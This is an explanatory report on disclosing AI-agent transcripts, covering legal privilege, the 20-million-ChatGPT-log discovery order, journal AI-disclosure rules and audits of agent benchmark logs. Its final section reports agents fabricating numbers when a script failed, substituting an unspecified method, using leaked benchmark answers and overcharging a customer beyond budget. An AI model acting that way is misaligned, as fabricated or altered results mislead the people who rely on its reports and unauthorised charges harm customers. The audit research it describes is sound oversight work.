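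The opposite danger is that companies will use lawyers to hide ordinary analysis. After *Heppner*, a cautious company might have its lawyers instruct the statistician to run the agent, then claim that the whole transcript is privileged. That claim shouldn't cover the results. Patti quotes a standard legal treatise for the principle that facts aren't privileged, even if a document that compiles them is protected. If analysis A gave a p-value of 0.09, that is a fact about the trial, whoever ordered the calculation. But the company could still withhold the document that contains it, so the agency would have to know to ask for the result.

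An agency could avoid much of this by tying its request to the trial data. It could require every prompt and tool result from any run that analysed the data, up to when the company settled on its reported method, including runs it discarded. That would be broader than the waiver in *Tremblay*, which covered only what the plaintiffs chose to rely on. The company could withhold a lawyer's questions, but it would have to keep the withheld text and list each gap with its time and author, as parties to a lawsuit do in a privilege log.

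Somebody must be able to check whether the withheld passages are protected. In Texas, Dorfman read the chats himself and released the pages that didn't qualify. FDA's reviewers can't do this for an application they are judging, because they would learn the legal advice while deciding whether it was protected. The agency would need a separate official to read disputed passages, or have to accept the company's word unless it was willing to go to court.

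An agency could avoid nearly all of these disputes by asking only for the tool, its version and the files the agent opened. Dominguez Braswell found that the name of Morgan's tool was not protected, and Dorfman made Tate Group list its inputs even though he protected its questions. But this request would not reveal the four analyses, because all four used the same file.

Separate sessions help only if no material passes between them. Some agents carry notes from one session to the next, and an agent with access to a shared project folder may open a lawyer's memo while looking for the trial data. The memo would then be in the statistician's transcript even though no lawyer had typed anything in that session. A company that expects to file its logs would have to block the agent's access to legal files before the analysis starts, much as Wieland ordered Tillman to do with Airbnb's files.

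## Twenty million ChatGPT logs and the privacy of users

Heppner, Warner and Tillman were parties to their cases, so each could argue in court about who should see their material. In a New York copyright case, OpenAI had to give its opponents 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit and no chance to object, and most will never learn that their chats were handed over.

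The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. In April 2025, a dozen such cases, including one by the Authors Guild, went to federal judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, a US rule that allows some uses of protected works without permission. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge, handles the disputes over evidence.

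### How the sample came about

In May 2024 the news publishers asked for ChatGPT logs "related to" their content, including both the users' questions and the answers. OpenAI (2025) explained in a December 2025 brief why it couldn't simply look them up. It compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every chat that mentioned the Times, it would have had to decompress billions of them. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample, but argued about its size.

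| Date | Step | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Publishers' first proposal | More than 1.4 billion |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's offer | Up to 20 million |
| July 2025 | Publishers' request to the court | 120 million |
| August 2025 | Sample the two sides used | Nearly 20 million |
| March 2026 | Further logs that Wang ordered | 88 million |

The conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI left out its business and education customers and companies that use its models through an API, so the people exposed were those with ordinary consumer accounts.

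While the parties were negotiating, the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs. On 13 May 2025 Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve them, including chats users wanted to erase. Stein upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is plausible, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, so the order preserved some of the conversations users most wanted erased.

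OpenAI then spent months unpacking the sample and de-identifying it by removing names, contact information, account numbers and other details that identify people. In October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI had expected to hand over only the relevant ones.

OpenAI proposed searching the sample for agreed terms and for runs of consecutive words (n-grams) that also occur in the publishers' articles, and handing over only the conversations that matched. The publishers' expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant in this way, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI offered the results of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type of use without anyone reading them.

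### Why the judges ordered all of it

In a short first order in November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why the protective order and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" didn't protect users well enough. She pointed to a California case in which music publishers had obtained an entire sample of 5 million records from Anthropic. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, so the California judge had never weighed the users' privacy.

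In early December Wang refused to reconsider and gave fuller reasons. She found that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that all the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence, because it argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to newspapers. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, notes that Wang applied the traditional tests of relevance and proportionality to the logs. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to the authors who were suing, and refused to let it wait for Stein's decision (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates*, 2025).

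The publishers wrote to Wang that OpenAI's concern for privacy was a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). OpenAI had meanwhile told its customers directly that the Times was demanding "your private ChatGPT conversations".

Its best legal argument came from *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York. A trial judge had ordered defendants to hand over thousands of wiretapped phone calls, and the appeals court held that he should have first limited the order to relevant calls, because hundreds of innocent people were on the recordings. The court added that a protective order was not enough, since the other side would still hear everything.

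Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Like Oliver in the Oreskes dispute, he could overturn a magistrate judge only for a clear error. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, whereas the callers didn't know they were being recorded, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). He also found that a judge doesn't have to choose the least burdensome form of production (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)).

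The point about voluntary disclosure is the weaker part of this reasoning. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a diagnosis has chosen to share it with OpenAI, but not with a newspaper's lawyers. Rakoff nevertheless adopted much the same view in *Heppner* six weeks later, citing a recent decision from the same district, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. Dominguez Braswell took the opposite view in *Morgan*. Wang's finding on relevance is a better reason for treating the logs differently from the wiretaps, because OpenAI had itself made ordinary use of ChatGPT part of its defence.

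Some critics blamed OpenAI for having the logs at all. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* suggests the problem might not have arisen if the company had collected less data and kept it for less time. The preservation order only partly answers this criticism, because the sample ends in November 2024, six months before Wang issued the order, and OpenAI had been storing those conversations for its own reasons.

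### The Times's own chats

Wang had earlier refused to make the Times produce logs of its staff's use of an internal AI tool. She estimated that checking more than 80,000 entries for privileged material would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. She also found the logs irrelevant to the central issue.

OpenAI complained that journalists' private information was protected even when it did not identify them, while its users' was not. Wang's different findings on relevance partly explain this, but the two groups were still treated unequally. Her estimate for the Times comes to about a minute per entry. At that pace, one person would need more than 160 years of full-time work to check 20 million conversations, so software handled them instead. Some users had presumably typed in advice from their own lawyers, which nobody was going to look for.

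### What the logs have shown so far

In October 2026 OpenAI used the sample in its own defence, telling Stein that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI's figure is about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' earlier estimate of 200 to 1,200 was for conversations relevant to their works, a broader group.

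The rate is low, but OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations. If that rate held across 20 billion of them, ChatGPT would have reproduced articles word for word about 24,000 times. A search for verbatim text also misses close paraphrase.

OpenAI could have calculated the same rate under its own proposal without giving anyone the other conversations, but the publishers would have had to trust its search. With the full sample, the publishers' experts could do their own count, and the two sides now seem to be arguing about what the tiny number means rather than whether it is right.

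The parties dispute how far the publishers could have trusted OpenAI's searches. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If they are right, the argument that a sample was necessary was misleading.

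The logs may not decide the case. The publishers' request for a ruling without trial covers only training, and that question doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT repeats an article. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that Stein had not yet ruled on fair use in early November.

### Where sampling, de-identification and restricted access fail

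Wang and Stein relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small fraction of the logs, OpenAI had de-identified it, and the protective order limited who could see it.

Sampling exposes fewer people but does not protect those whose chats are in the sample. It also makes the search less useful when the event is rare. At the rate OpenAI reported, a sample of 20,000 conversations would have had about a 98% chance of containing no verbatim copy, and the court would have learned almost nothing about copying from it.

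A random sample also represents only the pool it came from. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Copying was presumably more common before the filter. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered", so they were probably not in the pool when the parties drew their sample. Chats that users had permanently deleted couldn't be in it either.

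De-identification fails when the details in a conversation identify the user. Take an invented message: "I run the only pharmacy on our island, and my doctor says I have epilepsy. Can I still work alone?" It contains no name, address or number, so software that looks for those would leave it unchanged. If the user later asks about the ferry to a particular town, a reader can quickly find the pharmacy and learn that the person who runs it has epilepsy.

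People have been identified from much less text. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters worked out who one of them was from her searches. OpenAI cited the episode against the Times. The ChatGPT sample is safer in one respect. AOL had grouped each person's searches together, whereas few users would have many conversations in a random sample of 20 million from tens of billions. But a single conversation can be long, and people explain themselves to a chatbot in a way they don't to a search engine.

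Disclosing a chat can be harmful even if it is perfectly anonymous. OpenAI's witnesses swore that its process for anonymizing chats wasn't designed to remove confidential source code or trading strategies, which are valuable to a competitor even if the author is unknown.

Access restrictions work only if everyone with access follows them, and the number of people with access is growing. The news publishers' lawyers and experts received the sample first, and the authors' side was next. Nobody can read 20 million conversations, so the experts have to run software over them. Tillman's case shows how easily someone can break a protective order by giving a program access to a folder. If a chat leaked, the user might never find out, and a user who did would have trouble proving where the leak came from.

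### Which safeguards an agency or journal could copy

A company that files an agent transcript is in a much stronger position than a ChatGPT user. It chose the tool, it can learn the filing rule before it starts, and it can object on its own behalf. The patients or customers whose details appear in the tool results are in the same position as the ChatGPT users. They didn't write the prompts, and nobody will ask them before the transcript goes to a reviewer.

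Restricted access is the easiest safeguard to copy, and FDA already provides it through its duty of secrecy. A journal would find it harder to restrict access because its reviewers are volunteers who may work for a rival laboratory, and it can't fine them for a leak. It would do better to leave the full transcript with the author's university and let one named editor read it there.

De-identification should work better on a submission than it did on ChatGPT's logs. OpenAI's software had to predict which words in a stranger's message were identifying. The painkiller company has the list of patients, so a program can search the transcript for every patient number and date of birth and replace each with a code. The program would still miss identifying details in doctors' notes, such as a side effect in "a retired lighthouse keeper". A person would need to catch those, or the company could keep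 such notes away from the agent. The company should also keep the original transcript, because a sponsor that removes patients' details could also remove an inconvenient analysis.

Sampling can show a court how often something happens, but it is of little use for checking a single submission. A reviewer who saw two random lines of the eight in the painkiller transcript would have a one-in-four chance of seeing line 7, where the agent chose its result. An agency could instead ask a few randomly chosen sponsors for complete transcripts, without exposing the records of patients in the other trials.

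OpenAI's rejected proposal may be more useful to an agency than it was to the court. A reviewer who wants to know how many analyses an agent ran could ask the company submitting the evidence to search its retained logs and file every tool call that produced a p-value, without any rows of patient data. Because the company would be searching its own logs, as OpenAI would have done, the agency would need the right to inspect the full log and rerun the search.

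## Journal rules on prompts and how authors follow them

In the ChatGPT case a judge could order OpenAI to produce its logs, but a journal editor who wants to see an author's prompts can only ask for them and reject the paper if the author refuses. Most publishers want to know whether an author used AI, but far fewer editors ask for prompts. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, read 49 policies for *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) and found that 44 require authors to disclose AI use.

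### Five sets of rules

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* asks authors to tell the journal at submission whether they used AI and, if so, to describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. A journal may treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that authors should name the tool and its purpose. The section doesn't mention versions or prompts, and it makes no exception for light editing.

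The journal *Science* has changed its position most. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced that authors could not use text from ChatGPT or similar tools. That November the *Science* journals dropped the ban but told authors to disclose the tool, its version and the "full prompt", according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. They seem to have since dropped the prompt requirement too. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, which goes through the current guidelines use by use, mentions only the model's name and version. Authors must give these in the methods section if AI analysed data or wrote code that changes what a program does, and in the acknowledgments if it drafted or translated text. They needn't declare language polishing or literature searches. The 2023 requirement would be hard to meet today, because an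 author who has worked with an agent for a week may have typed hundreds of prompts.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts AI uses by risk in *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. Authors may use AI for green tasks, such as polishing language. Amber tasks, such as recommending a statistical test, require human checking and disclosure. Red uses, such as fabricating data or having a language model do the core reasoning without disclosing it, are forbidden. Authors describe research uses in the methods section and add an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. One passage requires authors to declare prompts, tool versions and dates of use, but the instructions for the declaration don't repeat this, so an author could easily miss it. Springer Nature's earlier page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted AI copy-editing from disclosure, but authors should now declare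 it.

JAMA's editors updated their guidance in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary for rheumatologists, lists what authors must put in the acknowledgments when AI helped to prepare a manuscript: the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it. The list doesn't include prompts. Authors may not use AI to generate references or draft opinion pieces.

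Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, comes closest to a rule on logs. Authors add a declaration just before the references and describe any AI use in the research itself in the methods section, in a way that lets others reproduce it. Elsevier also tells authors to keep a separate record of how they used AI, which "may include" the tool's logs, the prompts and the outputs, and says they should be able to produce documentation if an editor asks. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that Elsevier doesn't require authors to declare a grammar check, but does require them to declare substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content.

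| | Tool and version | Prompts or logs | Where authors disclose | Exempt from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Tool only | Not mentioned | Cover letter and paper | Nothing stated |
| *Science* | Both | Full prompt in 2023, apparently dropped since | Cover letter, and methods or acknowledgments | Language polishing, literature searches |
| *Nature* | Both | Prompts, in one passage | Methods and a declaration at the end | Nothing stated, and copy-editing now counts |
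| JAMA | Both, with dates | Not mentioned | Methods or acknowledgments | Grammar and spelling checks |
| Elsevier | Tool, plus the version for research uses | Authors keep a record and show it on request | Methods or a declaration before the references | Grammar, spelling and punctuation checks |

If the painkiller company submitted its trial to one of these journals, the paper would have to mention the agent, and usually its version. Readers would learn about analyses A, B and C only if the author chose to describe them. Like FDA's inspector, an Elsevier editor could ask for the log but would need a reason. Elsevier's advice on keeping logs appears in an answer about preparing manuscripts, so it applies more clearly to an author who uses a chatbot to reorganise a paragraph than to one who uses an agent to analyse the data.

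Springer Nature's list of green uses could even mislead the statistician, because it includes data cleaning and "comparing methodological options". The invented drug came to look effective through a comparison of four ways to fill in missing scores. Choosing among those methods should be at least an amber use, the category where Springer Nature puts recommending statistical tests.

### Editors who ask for the prompt

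Smaller journals and specialist groups vary more. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, tell contributors to the American Journal of Political Science, which they edit, that "ChatGPT" is too vague a label. Authors must give the exact version or the dates of use, and describe who reviewed the output. Reiter and Berinsky ask authors to disclose AI use in data collection and statistical analysis as well as in writing, but not to provide prompts.

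PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, asks authors for their prompts. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an author who uses AI for analysis, tables, figures or code must describe this in the abstract and methods section. The author should also provide the full prompt behind the results, the tool and its version, and the date and time of the query. The World Association of Medical Editors made a similar request early on, for the "query structure, syntax" that authors used with a chatbot, as quoted in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, a collection that still lists *Science*'s old AI ban.

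Reporting guidelines, which list what a certain kind of study must describe, cover research that studies a language model or uses one as an instrument. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies that use language models, authors describe how they designed and selected their prompts and which data they used to develop them. The Philippine rule doesn't cover how authors selected their prompts. A researcher may try twenty wordings and publish the one that gave the best result, and the full text of that prompt would be accurate but would not show that the researcher had tried nineteen others.

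None of these editors requires authors to submit an agent transcript. Most journals are therefore at level 2 on the disclosure scale, a few are at level 3, and Elsevier asks for a loose form of level 4.

### Estimating how many authors stay silent

Researchers measure how well authors follow journal rules by comparing the number of papers that disclose AI use with an estimate of the number that contain AI text.

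He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025 about 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these, 3,556 journals, required disclosure. To estimate AI use, He and Bu counted the adjectives in the abstracts of a whole group of papers and treated the group as a mixture of human and AI writing:

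observed frequency of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

α is the AI share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pivotal" appears once per 1,000 abstracts written by humans and 11 times per 1,000 written by a chatbot. If it now appears three times per 1,000, α is 20%. The real method uses many adjectives and finds the α that best fits them all.

The AI share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, about 0.1%, whose authors disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated AI share was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high.

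He and Bu found that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. This overstates how often authors break the rules, because the method can't tell polishing from drafting, and some publishers exempted polishing. Under the policy in force until at least mid-2025, an author who had ChatGPT smooth the English of a paper for a Springer Nature journal didn't have to disclose it, but He and Bu's figure would still count the paper as undisclosed use. Glynn, a critic whom Bradford quotes in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because the term has no clear limit.

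The disclosed share may also be an underestimate. The 76 papers had statements in the methods or acknowledgments, but Elsevier's authors put theirs in a separate section, which the search may have missed. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched 1.8 million articles for disclosures, including those in Elsevier's standard wording, and found them in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. The disclosures were concentrated at Elsevier.

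Statistical detection can also overestimate AI use because people learn words from what they read. If researchers have picked up "pivotal" from chatbots, α rises even when they write every sentence themselves. He and Bu checked their estimate against three other methods, but two of these also count words and would have the same error. The third, a commercial detector, agreed less closely. The results also don't prove that the policies had no effect, because He and Bu knew which journals had a policy but not when each adopted it, and a policy can only influence papers written afterwards.

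The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has better evidence, because it requires disclosure at submission and can examine every manuscript it receives. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to AACR's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT came out, and those early flags must be false alarms. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be mistakes. There could be more if human writing has drifted towards the chatbots' style, but hardly enough to explain the rise. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, cites *Nature*'s report that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use.

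The figure depends on the detector setting and the sample. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) describes work by Richard She at Nanyang Technological University, who also used Pangram's detector, on biomedical papers published in 2025. It classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of them.

### Where authors do disclose

Disclosure rates differ far more than estimates of AI use do.

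| Where | Who disclosed |
|---|---|
| 75,172 papers in leading journals, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026, a conference on machine learning | 64% |

The BMJ figure comes from *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues. The publisher required every author to disclose AI use, and authors did so in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%). The paper compares this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. The comparison exaggerates the gap between use and disclosure, since researchers who sometimes use AI won't have used it on every paper, but it is still hard to believe that only 5.7% of submissions involved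 AI.

The two conference figures come from *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026). Mohapatra and Pruthi used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find and classify 13,867 disclosure statements, and checked samples of its output against human readers' judgments. ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI in the paper, and EMNLP let authors answer in a submission checklist. Computer scientists are more at ease with AI than surgeons are, so the format can't be the only reason they disclose more. But Elsevier's set declaration is also associated with more disclosure, and other publishers could copy it at almost no cost.

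Many papers can disclose AI use without telling readers much. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions by unconnected authors. It says that the model took no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, but a detector flagged the statement itself as AI-written. A prompt would be harder to reuse this way because it has to fit the paper, though an author could still invent one.

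Most disclosures also concern the least important uses. At ICLR, 96.5% of them mention editing the paper, 16.1% mention code and 2.1% mention synthetic data. Only about one in ten ICLR submissions therefore disclosed AI help with code, although they come from the research community that builds these tools. In the BMJ group, 44 of 25,114 submissions reported using AI to collect or analyse data. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who saw more need to disclose substantive uses than editing. On a scale from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary), they rated synthetic data 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability fell in the "rarely" range. They also saw more need for disclosure when the AI had done most of the work with loose supervision. Fewer than half thought authors should name the model, the one detail that nearly every journal requires.

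### The price of candour

Authors may not disclose AI use because they expect disclosure to count against them, and experiments partly support that expectation. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people consistently trusted individuals and organisations less once they disclosed using AI. Niszczota and Conway asked 402 American lay people about a researcher who delegated part of a study to either a language model or a PhD student. According to Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, the participants found delegation to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate work. They were not told whether the researcher had checked the output.

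The new experiment in *LLM or Human?* used research abstracts, and its results are more encouraging, as Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise them. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity. Abstracts written entirely by a model scored lowest on quality and trust. When there was no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from. Disclosure ended the speculation and made readers trust the text more. If that holds generally, authors who don't disclose AI use avoid distrust only as long as readers don't suspect it, and readers increasingly do.

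These studies tested readers, not editors deciding whether to publish. The nearest evidence about editors is from the AACR, where manuscripts with AI text were substantially more likely to fail to reach peer review, wherever the authors worked. But that finding concerns AI text, not whether authors disclosed using AI, and weak manuscripts may simply contain more AI writing.

Researchers have reasons besides fear for not disclosing AI use. In a survey of 777 researchers that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, these included having decided for themselves that their use was appropriate and regarding AI as normal. Most ICLR authors did disclose, which suggests that the penalty for disclosing shrinks when colleagues do the same. But nearly half of their statements list things they had not used AI for, which looks defensive.

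Authors who write in a second language have the most to lose from disclosure, because a reviewer who reads that AI translated the paper learns something about the author that has no bearing on the science. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding statements about language help from reviewers until they finish their reviews, and an editor could do the same with prompts about wording. But reviewers need prompts about data and methods to do their work. No experiment described here has tested whether seeing those prompts would lower or raise a reviewer's trust.

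### Whether responsibility is enough

Editors can respond to requests for prompts by saying that authors are responsible for a paper however they wrote it. JAMA's editors call this a "foundational tenet," as quoted in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The preprint server arXiv applies the same principle by banning scientists for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious AI output, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). Its chairman says authors have "full responsibility" for what they publish under their names.

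Readers don't need the prompt to catch an invented reference, because it is wrong whatever prompt produced it and anyone can check whether the article exists. They also don't need to see an author's request to "make this paragraph clearer" to judge whether the paragraph is clumsy or misleading.

But responsibility has consequences only after somebody finds a fault, and reviewers usually miss a result picked from many analyses, as Miao and colleagues showed in an experiment. An author who read only the agent's final paragraph can also accept full responsibility in good faith without knowing what the agent discarded.

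Mirończuk goes further, arguing that authors should be able to understand, justify and defend every claim in their part of a paper, and that no disclosure, however complete, proves they can. An author could attach 350 pages of prompts and still be unable to explain the statistics. But an editor could use the transcript to decide what to ask, and a question such as "why did you report D?" tests understanding better than a signed declaration does.

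Mirończuk also separates routine from cognitive delegation, based on how the author uses the model's output rather than on the type of task. An author who has a model collect possible references, then assesses each one and doesn't treat the list as complete, has delegated a routine job. If the model's output determines which sources count, the delegation is cognitive. By that test, whether Naomi Oreskes treated the AI's list as complete matters more than her team's use of AI to search Shell's files. Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Mirończuk describes, would similarly make disclosure mandatory when AI produces evidence, analysis or content that affects a study's conclusions or directly shapes the text, and optional when AI is used for editing or finding references.

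### When the prompt is the method

The case for including prompts in the record is strongest where a model's answers are the data, as in He and Bu's own study. GPT-4o-mini did much of the sorting of thousands of journal policies, with a prompt that told it to choose exactly one of four categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the policies again, and people settled the disagreements. He and Bu counted journals that called their policy "open" but required disclosure as requiring it. They left out rules that covered only reviewers or images. An instruction to count those rules would have moved any journal with only such rules from the group without a policy to the group with one, and the study mainly compares those two groups.

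He and Bu print their prompts in the supplement, so readers can see these choices and disagree with them. Readers have always expected a survey to include its questionnaire for the same reason. A statement that the authors take full responsibility for the classification wouldn't replace the prompts. Objections that are strong elsewhere are weak here, because such a prompt is usually short, contains no client's secrets or patient's details, and was written to produce a scientific result.

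The prompt alone doesn't show whether the model followed it. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore had three people label 100 disclosures and compared Gemini's labels with theirs. Gemini scored 96.5% on the details of each statement and 90.6% on the tasks, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. If a journal asked for the prompt, the model version and a comparison like this, reviewers could judge most research that uses a model as a measuring instrument, though they might still be unable to repeat the run exactly.

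An agent that analyses a trial fits this pattern less well, because the data come from patients and the agent supplies the method. Under the Philippine journal's rule, the painkiller company would print its request to "choose a suitable method", but the agent's search for one would appear only in the transcript. Few reviewers will read a transcript, but a journal could require authors to report every analysis that an agent ran on the main outcome, with its result, which for the painkiller paper would be a table with four rows. The journal could also require authors to keep the log in case an editor wants to check the list.

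## Whether transcripts can be audited: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard logs

An editor who asked an author for an agent's log would then have to check it. Researchers who test AI agents already check logs, and one group has published thousands that anyone can download. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, compares agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, whose tasks include booking flights, repairing software and reproducing the results of scientific papers. The runs cost about $40,000, and the logs cover 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls.

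These logs are easier to audit than transcripts from a real submission because the testers knew the right answers, ran the software that kept the logs and had no product to sell.

### What the scores concealed

The leaderboard scores each agent only on whether its final answers were right. To examine more than the answers, Kapoor and colleagues took 2,184 transcripts, about a tenth of the total, from four of the benchmarks. They loaded them into Docent, a program in which a language model (here GPT-5) reads each transcript and answers a question about it. They wrote six questions for each benchmark, such as whether the agent had cheated, broken an instruction or checked its own work. They started with simple wording and revised it until each question explained how to decide every case.

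Agents with the same score behaved very differently. In a simulated airline office, one agent charged a customer $2,010 on a budget of $1,000, and to the wrong payment method. In eight cases, agents researching a question on the web came across the benchmark's answer there, though not all of them used it. The cases closest to the invented painkiller trial involved agents that had to reproduce published research. One of them couldn't get a script to run, so it put made-up numbers into the file. Another, which used GPT-5, calculated its results by a method other than the one specified.

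The logs also exposed a mistake by the testers. The official airline agent came with a file of worked examples, some of which were real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on these runs before the log analysis revealed the leak, and they discarded the results. Kirgis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the leaderboard, later reviewed the airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50. Without those tasks, the average score on a strict measure that requires success in five out of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so logs can reveal when a low score is due to a faulty test as well as when an agent is at fault.

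People then read 116 transcripts that GPT-5 had flagged, on one question for each of three benchmarks, and agreed with 87%, 100% and 94% of the flags. They didn't check the transcripts that GPT-5 had passed, because it is much harder to establish that a long transcript contains no fault, so nobody knows how many faults GPT-5 missed.

### Six hours a run

The published totals give a rough idea of how long a person would need to read the logs:

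2.5 billion tokens ÷ 21,730 runs ≈ 115,000 tokens a run

115,000 tokens × 0.75 words per token ≈ 86,000 words

86,000 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 345 minutes, or almost six hours

One person would need more than 60 years of full-time work to read all the logs.

This is an upper bound if the total includes repeated text. A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the agent's software normally resends the whole conversation at every step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the first call contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. The calls total 210,000 tokens, but only 20,000 are new. If the leaderboard's runs followed this pattern, the average run would contain about 11,000 tokens of new text, which a person could read in 33 minutes. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), where the transcripts were short, reviewers spent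 8 to 12 minutes on each run of a group of agents that monitor industrial equipment.

Sampling cuts the work further. If a share p of all runs contain a certain fault, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A reader who finds no fault can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below p once that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a fault in 1% of runs, n is 299. For 5%, it is 59.

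| After a clean sample, the fault occurs in | Runs to read | Hours, at almost six hours a run | Hours, at 33 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of runs | 59 | 340 | 32 |
| Under 1% of runs | 299 | 1,720 | 165 |

The calculation holds only if the recipient chooses the runs at random, since a company that picked its own 59 could pick clean ones. It also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. A reader who misses half of them would have to find no faults in 598 runs, instead of 299, to rule out a 1% fault rate with the same confidence.

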